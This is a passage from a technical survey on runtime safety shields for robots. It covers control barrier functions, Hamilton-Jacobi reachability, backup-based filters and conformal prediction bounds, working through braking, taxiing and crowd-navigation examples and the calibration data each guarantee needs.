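Real robots have continuous positions and speeds, so the designer has no cells to mark but still has to work out from which states the robot can avoid harm. For example, suppose a wheeled robot approaches a wall at 1 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and starts to brake 0.1 s after the command. It travels 0.1 m during the delay and v²/(2a) = 0.25 m while braking, so it needs 0.35 m to stop.

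Suppose the shield checks the robot every 0.1 s, and the policy proposes to keep the same speed. At 0.5 m from the wall, the shield allows this, because the robot will be at 0.4 m at the next check and will still have room to stop. At 0.4 m, it rejects the same proposal, because the robot would be at 0.3 m at the next check, too close to stop in time. The robot brakes instead and stops 5 cm from the wall.

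At 0.3 m from the wall, the shield commands full braking, but the robot still hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. Braking is still worthwhile because it removes 80% of the kinetic energy, but the guarantee no longer holds. If the model is right, a shielded robot that starts with enough room never reaches this state. It can still end up there if someone steps in front of it, because the model assumes a fixed wall.

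### Changing the command as little as possible

The shield in this example either accepts the policy's command or brakes fully. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function b(x) of the state x that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state the robot has some command u for which

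ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. At each moment, the filter solves

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(b(x)),

which gives the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed. For the many robots whose motion depends linearly on the command, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

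For the braking robot, a suitable function is b = d − v²/4, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, ignoring the delay for simplicity. At 0.5 m and 1 m/s, b is 0.25. If α(b) = 2b and the policy proposes to hold its speed, the condition requires a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², and the filter commands exactly that. If the robot were still moving at 1 m/s at 0.25 m, the condition would require the full 2 m/s². The robot therefore starts braking earlier and more gently than with an on-off shield. A steeper α would let the policy keep its speed for longer. The condition also steers the robot back if noise or a modeling error pushes it slightly outside the safe set.

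The hard part is finding b. The distance to the wall, the simplest candidate, does not work because its rate of change is −v and braking cannot change the speed instantly, so no command can satisfy the condition when the distance reaches zero. Ames and colleagues describe an alternative in which the engineer picks an evasive maneuver, such as braking or swerving, and defines b(x) as the smallest safety margin the robot would have at any point during that maneuver. For full braking toward a wall, this gives d − v²/4.

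### Computing the largest safe set

A safe set built from one maneuver omits any state from which only a different maneuver would work. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability considers every possible sequence of commands and, like the drone game, assumes an opponent. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One aircraft's controls are the commands, and the other's movements are the disturbance.

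The calculation starts from a function ℓ(x) that is zero or negative exactly in the unsafe states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state x at time t is

W(x, t) = inf_d sup_u min ℓ(x(τ)), with the minimum over all times τ from t to T.

This is the closest the robot comes to the unsafe set if it makes the best use of its commands u while the disturbance d does its worst. The disturbance can respond to the robot's commands so far but cannot anticipate later ones. If W is positive, the robot can stay safe until time T. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give the equation that determines W:

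min{∂W/∂t + maxᵤ min_d ∇W · f(x, u, d), ℓ(x) − W} = 0, with W(x, T) = ℓ(x),

where f gives the rate of change of the state. A computer solves it backward from time T. The first term describes how the value changes under the best command and the worst disturbance. The second term keeps W from exceeding the current margin ℓ(x), so a collision counts even if the robot moves away afterward.

The result is the largest possible safe set. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that this set contains every other set of safe states in which the robot could remain, so no correct certificate is less conservative. The calculation also supplies the best evasive command in each state. A robot that always followed those commands usually couldn't do its job, because it would never get any closer to danger. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical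 Control* (2021) describes the common practice of following the policy until W is close to zero, then switching to the evasive command.

W takes a long time to compute when a robot has many variables, because the standard method calculates it on a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the braking robot's distance and speed need 10,000 grid points. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ points. DeepReach, a method that Paudel and Borquez use, avoids the grid by training a neural network to satisfy the equation at randomly sampled states. The network only approximates W, so a designer needs further evidence before relying on it as a guarantee.

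### Checking that a backup still works

Predictive shields check safety by simulation during operation instead of calculating a safe set in advance. The engineer supplies a backup maneuver and a set of states in which the robot can remain safely, such as standing still away from traffic. The shield simulates the policy for a time T_S and then the backup for a time T_B. It accepts the plan only if the simulated robot stays safe throughout and ends in one of the supplied states. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) proposes a filter that passes or modifies commands in real time for autonomous and assisted racing, where too much caution slows the car.

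Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three designs in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. The first, model predictive shielding, sets T_S to one control interval, so it tests whether the backup will still work at the next check. The braking robot passed this test at 0.5 m and failed it at 0.4 m. The second, gatekeeper, tries many values of T_S and accepts the policy's command if any gives a safe plan. The third, a backup control barrier function, uses the backup maneuver to define b and then adjusts the policy's command.

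One experiment compared the designs in a simulated hallway where an obstacle as wide as the corridor moves through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. A robot that stops in the hallway gets hit, so the backup is to drive into a pocket in the side wall. With model predictive shielding or the backup barrier function, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle came and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket once, left when the shield found a plan in which switching to the backup later would still be safe, and reached the goal. Gatekeeper left the policy in control for 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% for model predictive shielding and 28.8% for the barrier function.

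A shield that checks only whether switching to the backup soon would work can therefore be needlessly cautious. In the hallway scenario, the policy's path was safe for longer than the stricter shields could confirm. Searching over more switching times takes more computation, but Kim, Menon and colleagues cut the average time per decision from about 11 ms to 1.3 ms by checking the candidates in parallel. The comparison covers only a few simulated scenarios, with five trials in the hallway. All three designs still depend on a good backup and an accurate model.

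### Cost, fallbacks and the model

The computation a shield requires depends on how much of the world its model describes, and safety often depends on only a small part. A full model of a delivery drone on a grid with 36 cells, 36 possible delivery addresses and ten temperature levels has 12,960 states. Neither the address nor the temperature affects whether the drone hits a building, so the shield needs only the 36 cells. With such reductions, shields can handle environments with billions of states, though Könighofer and colleagues caution that real applications may need far more.

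A shield can also save effort by using the time between decisions to analyze only the situations the robot may reach in its next few steps. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that this method has no guaranteed upper limit on computing time. It therefore suits only robots that can safely halt until the analysis finishes, which a drone in a strong wind may be unable to do.

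Halting is a simple fallback, but it can be dangerous on a motorway or in the middle of a step, so the designer has to choose a fallback that suits the setting. The designer also has to decide what happens in a stuck state. In the 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or else the least risky action available. For the drone in cell 4A, the least risky action is to fly north, with a 14.3% chance of a crash. A shield can also relax its limit in such cases, but the certificate then has to state the relaxed limit.

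All these guarantees hold only if the model matches reality. Suppose oil on the floor halves the robot's braking to 1 m/s², so that it needs 0.6 m to stop. A shield that uses a dry-floor model and lets the robot continue when it is 0.5 m from an obstacle would allow a collision, even though it applied its rule correctly. An error in the estimated position can also cause a collision. A designer could guard against oil by assuming the weaker braking everywhere, but the robot would then keep 0.6 m away from obstacles on dry floors too. Some methods measure disturbances during operation and adjust the margin, but Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that a sudden increase in disturbances still leaves the robot temporarily unsafe.

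For some tasks, the model is hard to write down. The same survey gives the example of a robot that has to touch a person, where even defining safety mathematically is difficult, let alone predicting the contact. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a critic, a learned function that estimates the risk of each action. Its formal guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and its theoretical results focus on environments without randomness.

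## How are conformal bounds built into shields?

A shield relies on an estimate of where the robot is, a model of what each command will do, and often a forecast of where people will go. Any of these can be wrong. Conformal prediction can replace an estimate with a set of possibilities, or widen it by a margin, so that the truth falls inside with a stated probability. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe under every possibility in the set.

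Take the wheeled robot that approaches a wall at 1 m/s. It needs 0.35 m to stop and travels 0.1 m between checks, so a shield that knows the exact distance lets the policy keep its speed at 0.45 m or more. Now suppose the robot estimates the distance with a camera, and a tester compares 99 of its estimates with the true distances. The score is the estimated distance minus the true one, because only an overestimate makes the robot brake too late. If the 95th smallest score is 0.12 m, a new estimate is too high by more than 0.12 m with a probability of at most 5%. The shield subtracts this margin from the estimate d̂ and lets the robot continue only if

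d̂ − 0.12 m ≥ 0.45 m, or d̂ ≥ 0.57 m.

The distance at which the robot must already be braking grows in the same way, from 0.35 m to a camera estimate of 0.47 m. Suppose the camera estimates 0.50 m when the wall is really 0.40 m away. Without the margin, the shield would let the robot drive on to 0.30 m, where it can no longer stop in time. With the margin, the robot brakes at once and stops 5 cm from the wall. When the estimate is exact, the robot brakes 12 cm earlier than it had to. The 5% applies only to a single check, and a drive across a room involves dozens.

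### Every state the image could show

An aircraft that taxis by camera must estimate its position from each image. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) designed a shield for this situation in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They start with a probabilistic shield that assumes the aircraft always knows its true state. For each state s, this shield lists the actions A(s) whose lowest achievable risk is within the per-action limit λ. They then calibrate the neural network that reads the images so that it outputs a set of states Ŝ instead of a single state. A common way to do this is to score each calibration image by one minus the probability the network gave to the true state, compute the conformal threshold from these scores, and include in Ŝ every state whose score for a new image is at or below the threshold.

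The combined shield allows an action only if it is on the list of every state in the set:

A(Ŝ) = ⋂ A(s), over all s in Ŝ.

For example, suppose the network's prediction set contains two states, one with the aircraft slightly left of the centerline and one with it far left. Going straight and turning right are both safe in the first state, but only turning right is safe in the second, so the shield allows only the right turn. If the set also contains a state far to the right, where only a left turn is safe, no action is safe in all three states and the aircraft is in a stuck state.

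The method needs a model of how the aircraft moves, but it doesn't need a model of how the image depends on the aircraft's position on the taxiway, which would be very hard to write down. Shields based on the probability of each hidden state usually need this kind of image model.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They put the robot at random positions on a taxiway, collected 5,500 camera images, and used 15% of them for calibration. The network sorted each image into one of 15 states, which combined five distances from the centerline with three headings. The aircraft could go straight, left or right, with a small chance that wind or a faulty actuator would change the result. It failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far. The shield used a five-step lookahead, with λ set to 10%, 20% or 30% and the coverage level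 to 0.95, 0.99 or 0.995.

Scarbro and colleagues calculated the outcomes of these runs instead of driving the robot. They recorded in a table how often the network produced each set of states for each true state, and gave the table to a model checker, a program that computes probabilities over all possible runs of a model. They used it to calculate the chance of failing, getting stuck or finishing in runs of up to 30 steps for a policy that picks the worst allowed action, one that picks at random and one that picks the safest.

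Higher coverage led to fewer failures but more stuck states. The sets have to be larger to contain the true state more often, and the states in a larger set are less likely to share a safe action. At 0.95 coverage, the shielded aircraft finished more often than one whose shield used only the network's best guess. At 0.99 and 0.995, it finished less often, because it was very likely to get stuck. The best-guess shield never got stuck, because every state had at least one allowed action, but it generally failed more often. Lowering λ also produced more stuck states, because it shortened every state's list of allowed actions.

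Failures fall partly because the model ends a run when the aircraft gets stuck, and an aircraft that stops at step 3 cannot leave the taxiway at step 20. Whether stopping counts as safe depends on the fallback, which the study does not specify. The aircraft could take another picture, halt or call a human operator. The model also makes a fresh draw from the table of sets at every step, so it cannot represent low sun that misleads the camera for ten frames in a row. Taking a second picture would be a poor fallback in such glare, though a good one after a random error.

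The intended guarantee covers one action at a time. With probability at least 1 − α, the allowed action should have a lowest achievable risk of at most λ, provided the aircraft perceives its state perfectly from then on. Scarbro and colleagues leave even this guarantee to future work, because the calibration images would have to come from situations the shielded aircraft gets into. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating. They also leave open a bound on failure over a whole run, which they proved only for shields with perfect perception. Scarbro and Mangal later took a different approach in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), partly because changing the control policy can invalidate conformal coverage.

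### Why equally safe shields refuse different amounts

How conservative a shield must be to reach high coverage depends on how well the robot's perception separates safe situations from dangerous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examined this for shields that work inside a world model, a learned program that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. The shield receives only the latent and the proposed action.

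The shield's calibration uses only dangerous cases, as in the driver-warning system of Luo and colleagues. Here, those cases are hazards, meaning actions after which the backup policy could no longer keep the robot safe. A classifier gives each action a risk score. With 99 hazards and a 5% limit on missed hazards, the threshold is the fifth-lowest hazard score, and the shield accepts only actions that score below it.

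The limit on missed hazards holds no matter how poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier gives some hazards low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the shield block many safe actions. Two shields can therefore have the same certificate even if one blocks too many safe actions for the robot to do its job.

No classifier can tell a safe action from a hazardous one if the world model's latent omits the information that distinguishes them. In one example, a robot receives two images that differ only in the position of a block, and the same push is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. If the world model drops the block's position when it compresses the image, both scenes produce the same latent, and the shield has to treat them alike. This can easily happen because developers train a world model to predict its own next latent, which it can do well without keeping everything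 that matters for safety.

Mootz and colleagues measure the problem by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose 200 of a robot's 1,000 safe recorded actions share a cell with a hazard. If a shield makes one decision per cell, refusing a hazard means refusing its whole cell. To refuse every recorded hazard, the shield must therefore also refuse at least those 200 safe actions, or 20%. A deployed classifier can distinguish cases within a cell, so the overlap can be used to compare latents but is not a strict limit on real shields.

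One study compared three designs on a visual navigation task at the same conformal level. The first added a classifier to an unchanged world model, the second included the safety labels in the world model's training, and the third trained a separate image encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its shield refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model drops, but only if the camera captured it.

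They also prove that if a robot starts in a recoverable state, its probability of leaving the recoverable states in one step is at most the chosen limit. The proof requires a backup policy that works from every recoverable state, and conformal calibration does not provide one.

### Circles around people

A shield for a crowded place also needs to know where people will be by the time the robot gets there. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put a calibrated circle around each predicted position. Their method is a planner and not a separate shield, but later shields use the same circles:

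1. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position at several future times.
2. On calibration recordings, the tester measures how far the predictions were from the true positions, separately for each time ahead. The conformal threshold gives the radius of the circle.
3. The planner looks for a path whose distance from every predicted position is at least the required safety distance plus the radius.
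4. The robot carries out the first command of that path, observes the pedestrians again and repeats the process.

If the person is inside the circle, the triangle inequality ensures that the robot keeps its safety distance. Each step in a run of T steps gets an error rate of α/T, so the probability that at least one circle misses the person is at most the sum of these rates, α. Because the robot replans after every command, the proof only requires the circles for one step ahead to contain the person.

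Small error rates per step require large circles and a lot of data. With α = 5% and T = 20, each step is allowed an error rate of 0.25%, and the formula gives a finite radius only with at least 399 calibration recordings. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues used 2,000 in their test with three simulated pedestrians. All the circles they drew at the start contained the pedestrians in 498 of 500 new recordings, or 99.6%, when the guarantee required only 95%. Adding up the error rates is cautious because a pedestrian who is outside the circle at one step is often outside the next one too, and the sum counts both errors.

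In a second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and came closer to them than the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. The theorem does not cover this test, although Lindemann and colleagues take the result as confirming it, because they had changed the method. Each run had 60 planning steps, but they divided the 5% error rate by 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration recordings, so the error rates over a run add up to 10%. They also used the smallest radius found for each time ahead, and let the planner break the distance rule at a penalty when the car's real motion differed from the model. One violation in 100 runs is still good evidence about the simulated car, since it rules out violation rates above about 4.7% with 95% confidence.

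The theorem also assumes that a suitable path always exists and that the robot's movements do not affect the pedestrians. The first assumption fails when the circles fill the available space, leaving the robot no permitted action. The second fails whenever someone steps aside for the robot or walks up to look at it.

Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, used the circles to correct a navigation policy already trained by reinforcement learning. Their filter is a neural network. It receives the policy's planned path, the predicted positions and the radii, and outputs commands for the next seven steps that keep the robot close to the plan but outside the circles. The robot applies the first command, then the filter runs again.

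In 1,000 simulated runs among four moving agents, the filter reduced collisions from 49 to 10 and timeouts from 14 to 8, while the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. With a filter trained for a more cautious, rule-based controller, collisions fell from 3 to 2 and timeouts from 27 to 15, so the filter mainly helped that controller reach its goal in time. A filter whose margins assumed a bell-shaped error distribution covered all the true positions, but the robot took 10 seconds to reach its goal.

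The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. Strawn and colleagues claim it only if the filter avoids the circles, but the filter learns to do this through a penalty during training, which doesn't ensure that it will in a new situation. They also set α to 1% and T to 80 steps, which leaves 0.0125% per step and requires at least 7,999 calibration runs. They had only 1,000, for which their formula gives an infinite radius. Dividing α by the seven forecast steps instead would require only 699 runs, but the guarantee would cover just 0.7 seconds.

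To check whether the agents reacted to one another, test runs were grouped by how close the agents came, and prediction errors were compared across the groups. The errors looked almost the same except in the group where the agents stayed farthest apart, which had few runs. This evidence is indirect because all the agents followed one simulated policy designed to imitate polite pedestrians.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a control-barrier filter that uses conformal risk control to set its safety margin, based on how wrong its predictions about the barrier have been. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a planner that builds new shields during operation from calibrated forecast regions around moving agents.

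### When no plan passes

If a planner treats the circles as walls, it may find no path through a dense crowd. CoCoNav, a navigation system (Guo, Ni et al., 2026), avoids this by separating planning from checking. Its planner penalizes closeness to people but does not forbid it. The shield then checks the plan against the calibrated margins at each of the forecast's 12 steps. If it passes, the robot executes the plan's first command.

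If it fails, the shield checks a small library of contingency maneuvers, such as holding still, slowing down, or braking while turning. Among those that pass, it picks one with a large margin and a smooth, slow motion. If none passes, the robot brakes. Braking may fail the check too, for instance when someone is walking straight at the robot, and the robot then brakes anyway. Many shields simply assume that their fallback is safe. CoCoNav records each step at which it had no certified action, and the guarantee counts those steps:

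share of steps with too little clearance ≤ α + r_T + share of steps with an untracked person or no certified action.

Here α is the target error rate and r_T is a remainder that shrinks as the number of steps T grows. CoCoNav adjusts its margins after each observed forecast error, so the bound does not need exchangeable data. During operation, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) likewise adjusts the rule for when a learned safe policy takes over.

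The bound is much weaker than it may seem. It limits only the share of unsafe time steps over a long period, so an α of 5% would permit the robot to be too close to someone for three seconds in every minute, or for a whole day after 19 safe ones. The remainder, r_T, shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log T. If a tuning constant in the method is 1, r_T is still about 0.17 after 10,000 steps and 0.11 after a million. In a crowd where the robot often has no certified action, the last term can be the largest, although an operator can measure how often the robot has none.

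Guo and colleagues tested CoCoNav in a simulated 10-by-10-meter area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, who walked toward the robot, across its path or in all directions. CoCoNav reached its goal in 80% to 100% of trials in every setting, with collisions in at most 10%. With 12 people crossing its path, it succeeded in 80% of trials, while a planner that samples many possible paths succeeded in 10% and collided in all of them. A planner that built adaptive conformal regions into its path search had few collisions but became extremely cautious. With eight people walking toward the robot, it took 102 seconds, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and ran out of time in most trials. Its large regions left the robot making little progress, similar to the stuck states that high coverage produced in the taxiing study.

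Each setting had only ten trials. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Guo and colleagues report a collision rate of 10% for eight people walking in all directions, but 20% for the same setting in a separate comparison of calibration methods. These rates correspond to one and two collisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

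The evidence that the check helps is also weak. In a test without it, the robot's average closest distance to a person fell from 0.56 to 0.52 m, but the variation between trials was about as large as that difference. Guo and colleagues also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot with a camera and a laser scanner, but they report no success or collision rates for those runs. They acknowledge that the calibration covers only forecasting errors, not errors in the robot's estimates of where people are now.

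### Reachable sets from a learned model

The methods for people and taxiways assume the robot's own motion is known. When that motion is hard to describe with equations, engineers can train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use conformal prediction to bound the network's errors. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use this method, which they call conformal safety analysis, to verify a policy before it operates.

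The learned model and the policy together predict the state at each of the next K steps from a given starting state. The tester measures how far the true state was from the prediction at each step of 1,000 calibration runs. From these errors, the tester chooses a radius for each step so that the whole run stays within its radii with 90% probability. The states within the radius around the predicted state at step t form the reachable set for that step. The starting state passes if none of the K sets touches the unsafe set U.

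One test system is a cart that balances a pole, which violates its specification if the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians. If the model predicts a tilt of 0.12 at step 30 and the radius is 0.05, the set extends to 0.17 and that step passes. If the radius is 0.09, the set extends to 0.21, so the starting state fails even though the predicted run is safe. Comparing numbers is enough to check a simple limit like this one, and software that verifies neural networks can check more complicated limits.

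The tester then repeats the check for N new starting states, and V of them pass. Ma and colleagues give this lower bound on the probability that a run of K steps is safe:

(V/N − √(log(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

The square root allows for the chance that the tester drew unusually easy starting states. With their settings of N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.03. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.83, so the certificate cannot rule out violations in up to 17% of runs. A smaller α would raise this maximum but enlarge the reachable sets, so fewer starting states would pass.

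The theorem also has a gap, because it assumes that the 90% coverage holds for each starting state separately, while ordinary conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. This is easy to fix by subtracting α from the share of starting states that pass, instead of multiplying that share by 1 − α. The subtraction requires only average coverage and gives a similar result when nearly all starting states pass.

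Ma and colleagues also use the reachable sets in training, with a penalty that pushes the policy to keep its sets away from U. They compared the trained policies with five other safe reinforcement learning methods in seven simulated settings, including lane following, drones and the cart. For the cart, their policy kept a high safety bound for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the others had a useful bound beyond 20 steps (1 second). In some of the drone tests, other methods had equally long guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to barely move. Drones using the new policies flew toward their targets and earned much higher rewards. The new policies also spent very few steps in violation in runs much longer than the certified period.

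Lindemann and colleagues call this offline verification in their survey, and it does not block any actions while the robot is running. A shield could run the same check before every action, but the calibration would have to change because the radii apply to runs that begin in the tested starting states, and a shield would begin its predictions in the middle of a run. The radii are also valid for only one policy, so a developer who retrains it has to calibrate again.

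Conformal reachable sets also differ from Hamilton-Jacobi reachable sets, which contain every state the system could reach under the worst disturbance. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains a future run with a chosen probability but may not be close to the full reachable set. If a strong gust hits a drone in one run out of 200, a set with 90% coverage can leave out every state the gust leads to.

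### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Scarbro and colleagues | The true state is in the predicted set at one step | Calibration images like those the shielded robot will see; an accurate model of its motion |
| Mootz and colleagues | One step does not lead out of the recoverable states | Hazards like those in calibration; a backup policy that works |
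| Lindemann and colleagues | A whole run without a violation | Exact current positions; people who do not react to the robot; a safe path at every step |
| Strawn and colleagues | No violation during the forecast | The same accurate inputs and unresponsive people; a trained filter that always avoids the circles |
| Guo and colleagues | The long-run share of steps with too little clearance | Accurate current positions for the people it tracks |
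| Ma and colleagues | The first K steps from a random starting state | Exact knowledge of the state; an unchanged policy |

Each method calibrates one source of error and treats the others as absent or small. The crowd methods assume that the robot knows where people are now, while the taxiing shield was designed to handle uncertainty about the current state. Ma and colleagues name the assumption of perfect state observation as the most important open problem in their work. A VLA controlling a robot in a kitchen would face all of these errors at once.

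An engineer could add up the separate bounds. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example is a person, and the bounds are 0.12 m for the error in the distance estimate, 0.20 m for the forecast of the person's movement and 0.05 m for the predicted stopping distance, each with an error rate of 5%. The shield would then need a margin of 0.37 m on top of the 0.35 m for braking, and its error rate could be as high as 15%. Alternatively, the tester could calibrate a single score for the whole chain, such as the predicted gap between the robot and the person after stopping minus the true gap. The largest errors rarely coincide, so this would usually give a smaller margin at an error rate of 5%. But the tester would need recordings of the robot braking near people, and new ones after any change to the camera, the forecaster or the brakes.

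## What calibration data does a guarantee need?

A tester has to decide what counts as a case before asking how many cases are enough, who labels them and whether a simulator can supply some of them. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second contain 18,000 images, but for most of the guarantees a certifier would want, those images count as a single case because they all come from the same run.

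### Frames from one run are not separate cases

Frames from the same run are not independent calibration cases, because they share the same person, sleeves and lighting, so their errors tend to be alike. Suppose a tester records 40 runs of a robot arm working beside a person, with 500 frames in each, and measures the hand predictor's error in every frame. If the tester treats the frames as 20,000 independent cases and wants an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is the 19,981st smallest error. In the extreme case where the error is constant within each run, the 500 largest errors all come from the worst run, so the threshold is just the largest of 40 different errors. A new run exceeds it with a probability of 1/41, or 2.4%, which is 24 times the intended rate, and the prediction is then wrong in all 500 frames.

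*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) points out the same problem in medicine, where exchangeability fails when a database holds several observations of each patient. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) works with a weaker condition, in which the groups are exchangeable with each other and so are the observations within each group. Robot runs usually meet only the first half of this condition, because the frames in a run follow an order, as when the arm reaches, grasps and then lifts.

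One remedy is to pick a single random frame from each run. With 99 runs, this gives 99 exchangeable cases and a valid threshold for one random frame of a new run. For users who need a guarantee, Dunn and colleagues recommend a version that repeats the random draw. But a random frame is the wrong target for safety, because a robot that is accurate at most moments can still hit someone at its least accurate moment.

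Testers often give each episode a single score, the largest score of any step in it. If a new episode's largest score is at or below the threshold, the scores of all its steps are too, so the bound covers the whole episode. The steps within an episode may depend on each other in any way, and episodes may differ in length.

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) uses one calibration score per episode for robots that follow written directions through a building. At each step, the navigation policy gives a probability to every possible move, and the conformal method outputs a set of plausible moves. An episode's score comes from the policy's worst step, for instance one where it gave the correct move a low probability. On R2R, a collection of indoor routes, with a 90% target, sets calibrated on pooled steps contained the correct move at 85% to 89% of steps on average. Sets calibrated with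 one score per episode contained it at 94% to 99% of steps on average.

Feliren and colleagues blame the shortfall on the dependence between steps. But they calibrated in buildings the policies had seen in training and tested in new ones, so the change of buildings could also have caused it. When they mixed episodes from the same pool and split them at random, the share of routes covered from start to finish was within 0.2 percentage points of the target, as the theorem predicts.

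Scoring whole episodes makes the prediction sets larger, because a single difficult step can determine an episode's score. For one policy, DUET, the average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7. A shield that relied on such sets would block more actions, as in the taxiing study. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) likewise calls the maximum score over a run simple but conservative.

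Scaling the errors before combining them can reduce the margin for early steps. A forecast two seconds ahead is usually less accurate than one half a second ahead, so without scaling, the late errors set the margin for the early steps too. Ma and colleagues give each step its own weight before combining the errors into one score. They treat dividing α among the steps, as in the tests with pedestrians, as the naive alternative.

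### Small risks add up over a run

A bound on single actions can hold at every step and still leave the whole run too dangerous. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a hypothetical robot that must keep its probability of harm within four steps at or below 10%. At each step it can take a safe action, A, or a risky one, B, and it meets the limit if it takes B at most once. The article gives no risk for B, but 6% would fit, since the total risk would be 6% if the robot takes B once and 11.6% if it takes B twice.

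At the first step the shield allows B, because the robot could still meet the limit by choosing A at every later step. The shield repeats this check from scratch at the second step and allows B again for the same reason. A policy that takes B all four times has a 21.9% risk of harm, even though the shield approved every action.

The shield could instead record the first B and block another. In their article, Könighofer and colleagues consider such shields conservative and hard to compute, and object that they restrict the robot because of risks it has already survived. Forbidding B entirely works in this example, but in general it can leave a robot with no allowed action even when a safe policy exists. They therefore keep the original design and accept that a shielded policy may break the limit.

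Scarbro and colleagues prove how large the total can become. If the per-action limit is λ, the probability of a violation within n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′.

The risk that the shield calculates for an action includes the chance that the action leads directly to an unsafe state. That chance is therefore at most λ, so the robot gets through each step safely with probability at least 1 − λ. The bound does not depend on how far ahead the shield looks, although looking further ahead may make a particular robot safer.

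With λ = 0.01, the bound allows a 26% chance of a violation over 30 steps. To keep that chance at 1% over 100 steps, λ has to be about 0.0001. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. Keeping the chance at 1% over a ten-minute task would require a λ of about 1.7 in a million. At λ = 10%, the strictest setting in the taxiing study by Scarbro and colleagues, the bound would allow a 96% chance of a violation over 30 steps, even with perfect perception.

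These are worst cases, and a policy that seldom takes risks will do much better. But the bound cannot be tightened without knowing more about the policy or the task. Scarbro and colleagues give an example in which a policy keeps choosing an action with risk λ and reaches the bound exactly.

The theorem also assumes that the shield's model is correct, that the robot always knows its true state, that it starts in a state with at least one allowed action, and that it can never get stuck in a state with none. The last assumption is hard to satisfy. Suppose λ is 1%, and an action leads with 99% probability to a state where every option carries an immediate risk of 1.01%, and otherwise to a harmless state. The action's average risk is 0.9999%, which is below λ, so the shield allows it. But 99% of the time the robot then gets stuck, because every option's risk is above λ. Scarbro and colleagues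 use a similar construction to show that there is no general bound on the chance of getting stuck. Some older shields avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available, so at least one action is always allowed. However, they don't bound the risk over the whole run, because even the safest action may be very dangerous.

Conformal bounds on single actions add up in the same way. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a threshold so that a robot has at most an α chance of accepting a chunk of actions that would cause a spill. If α is 5% and the policy proposes ten such chunks in an episode, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 50%.

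An engineer could combine a bound for whole episodes with the theorem. Suppose the perception system's sets contain the true state throughout a run with 99% probability, and λ is 0.0001. Over 100 steps, the risk of a violation would be at most about 2%, with 1% from perception and 1% from the allowed actions. The calibration runs would have to come from the shielded robot, and the robot must still never get stuck.

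### How many episodes are enough?

Lindemann and colleagues show in their survey that a conformal threshold at level α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so it depends on a single case. For α = 5%, the minimum is 19 episodes, which leaves a 14% chance that the true error rate is above 10%.

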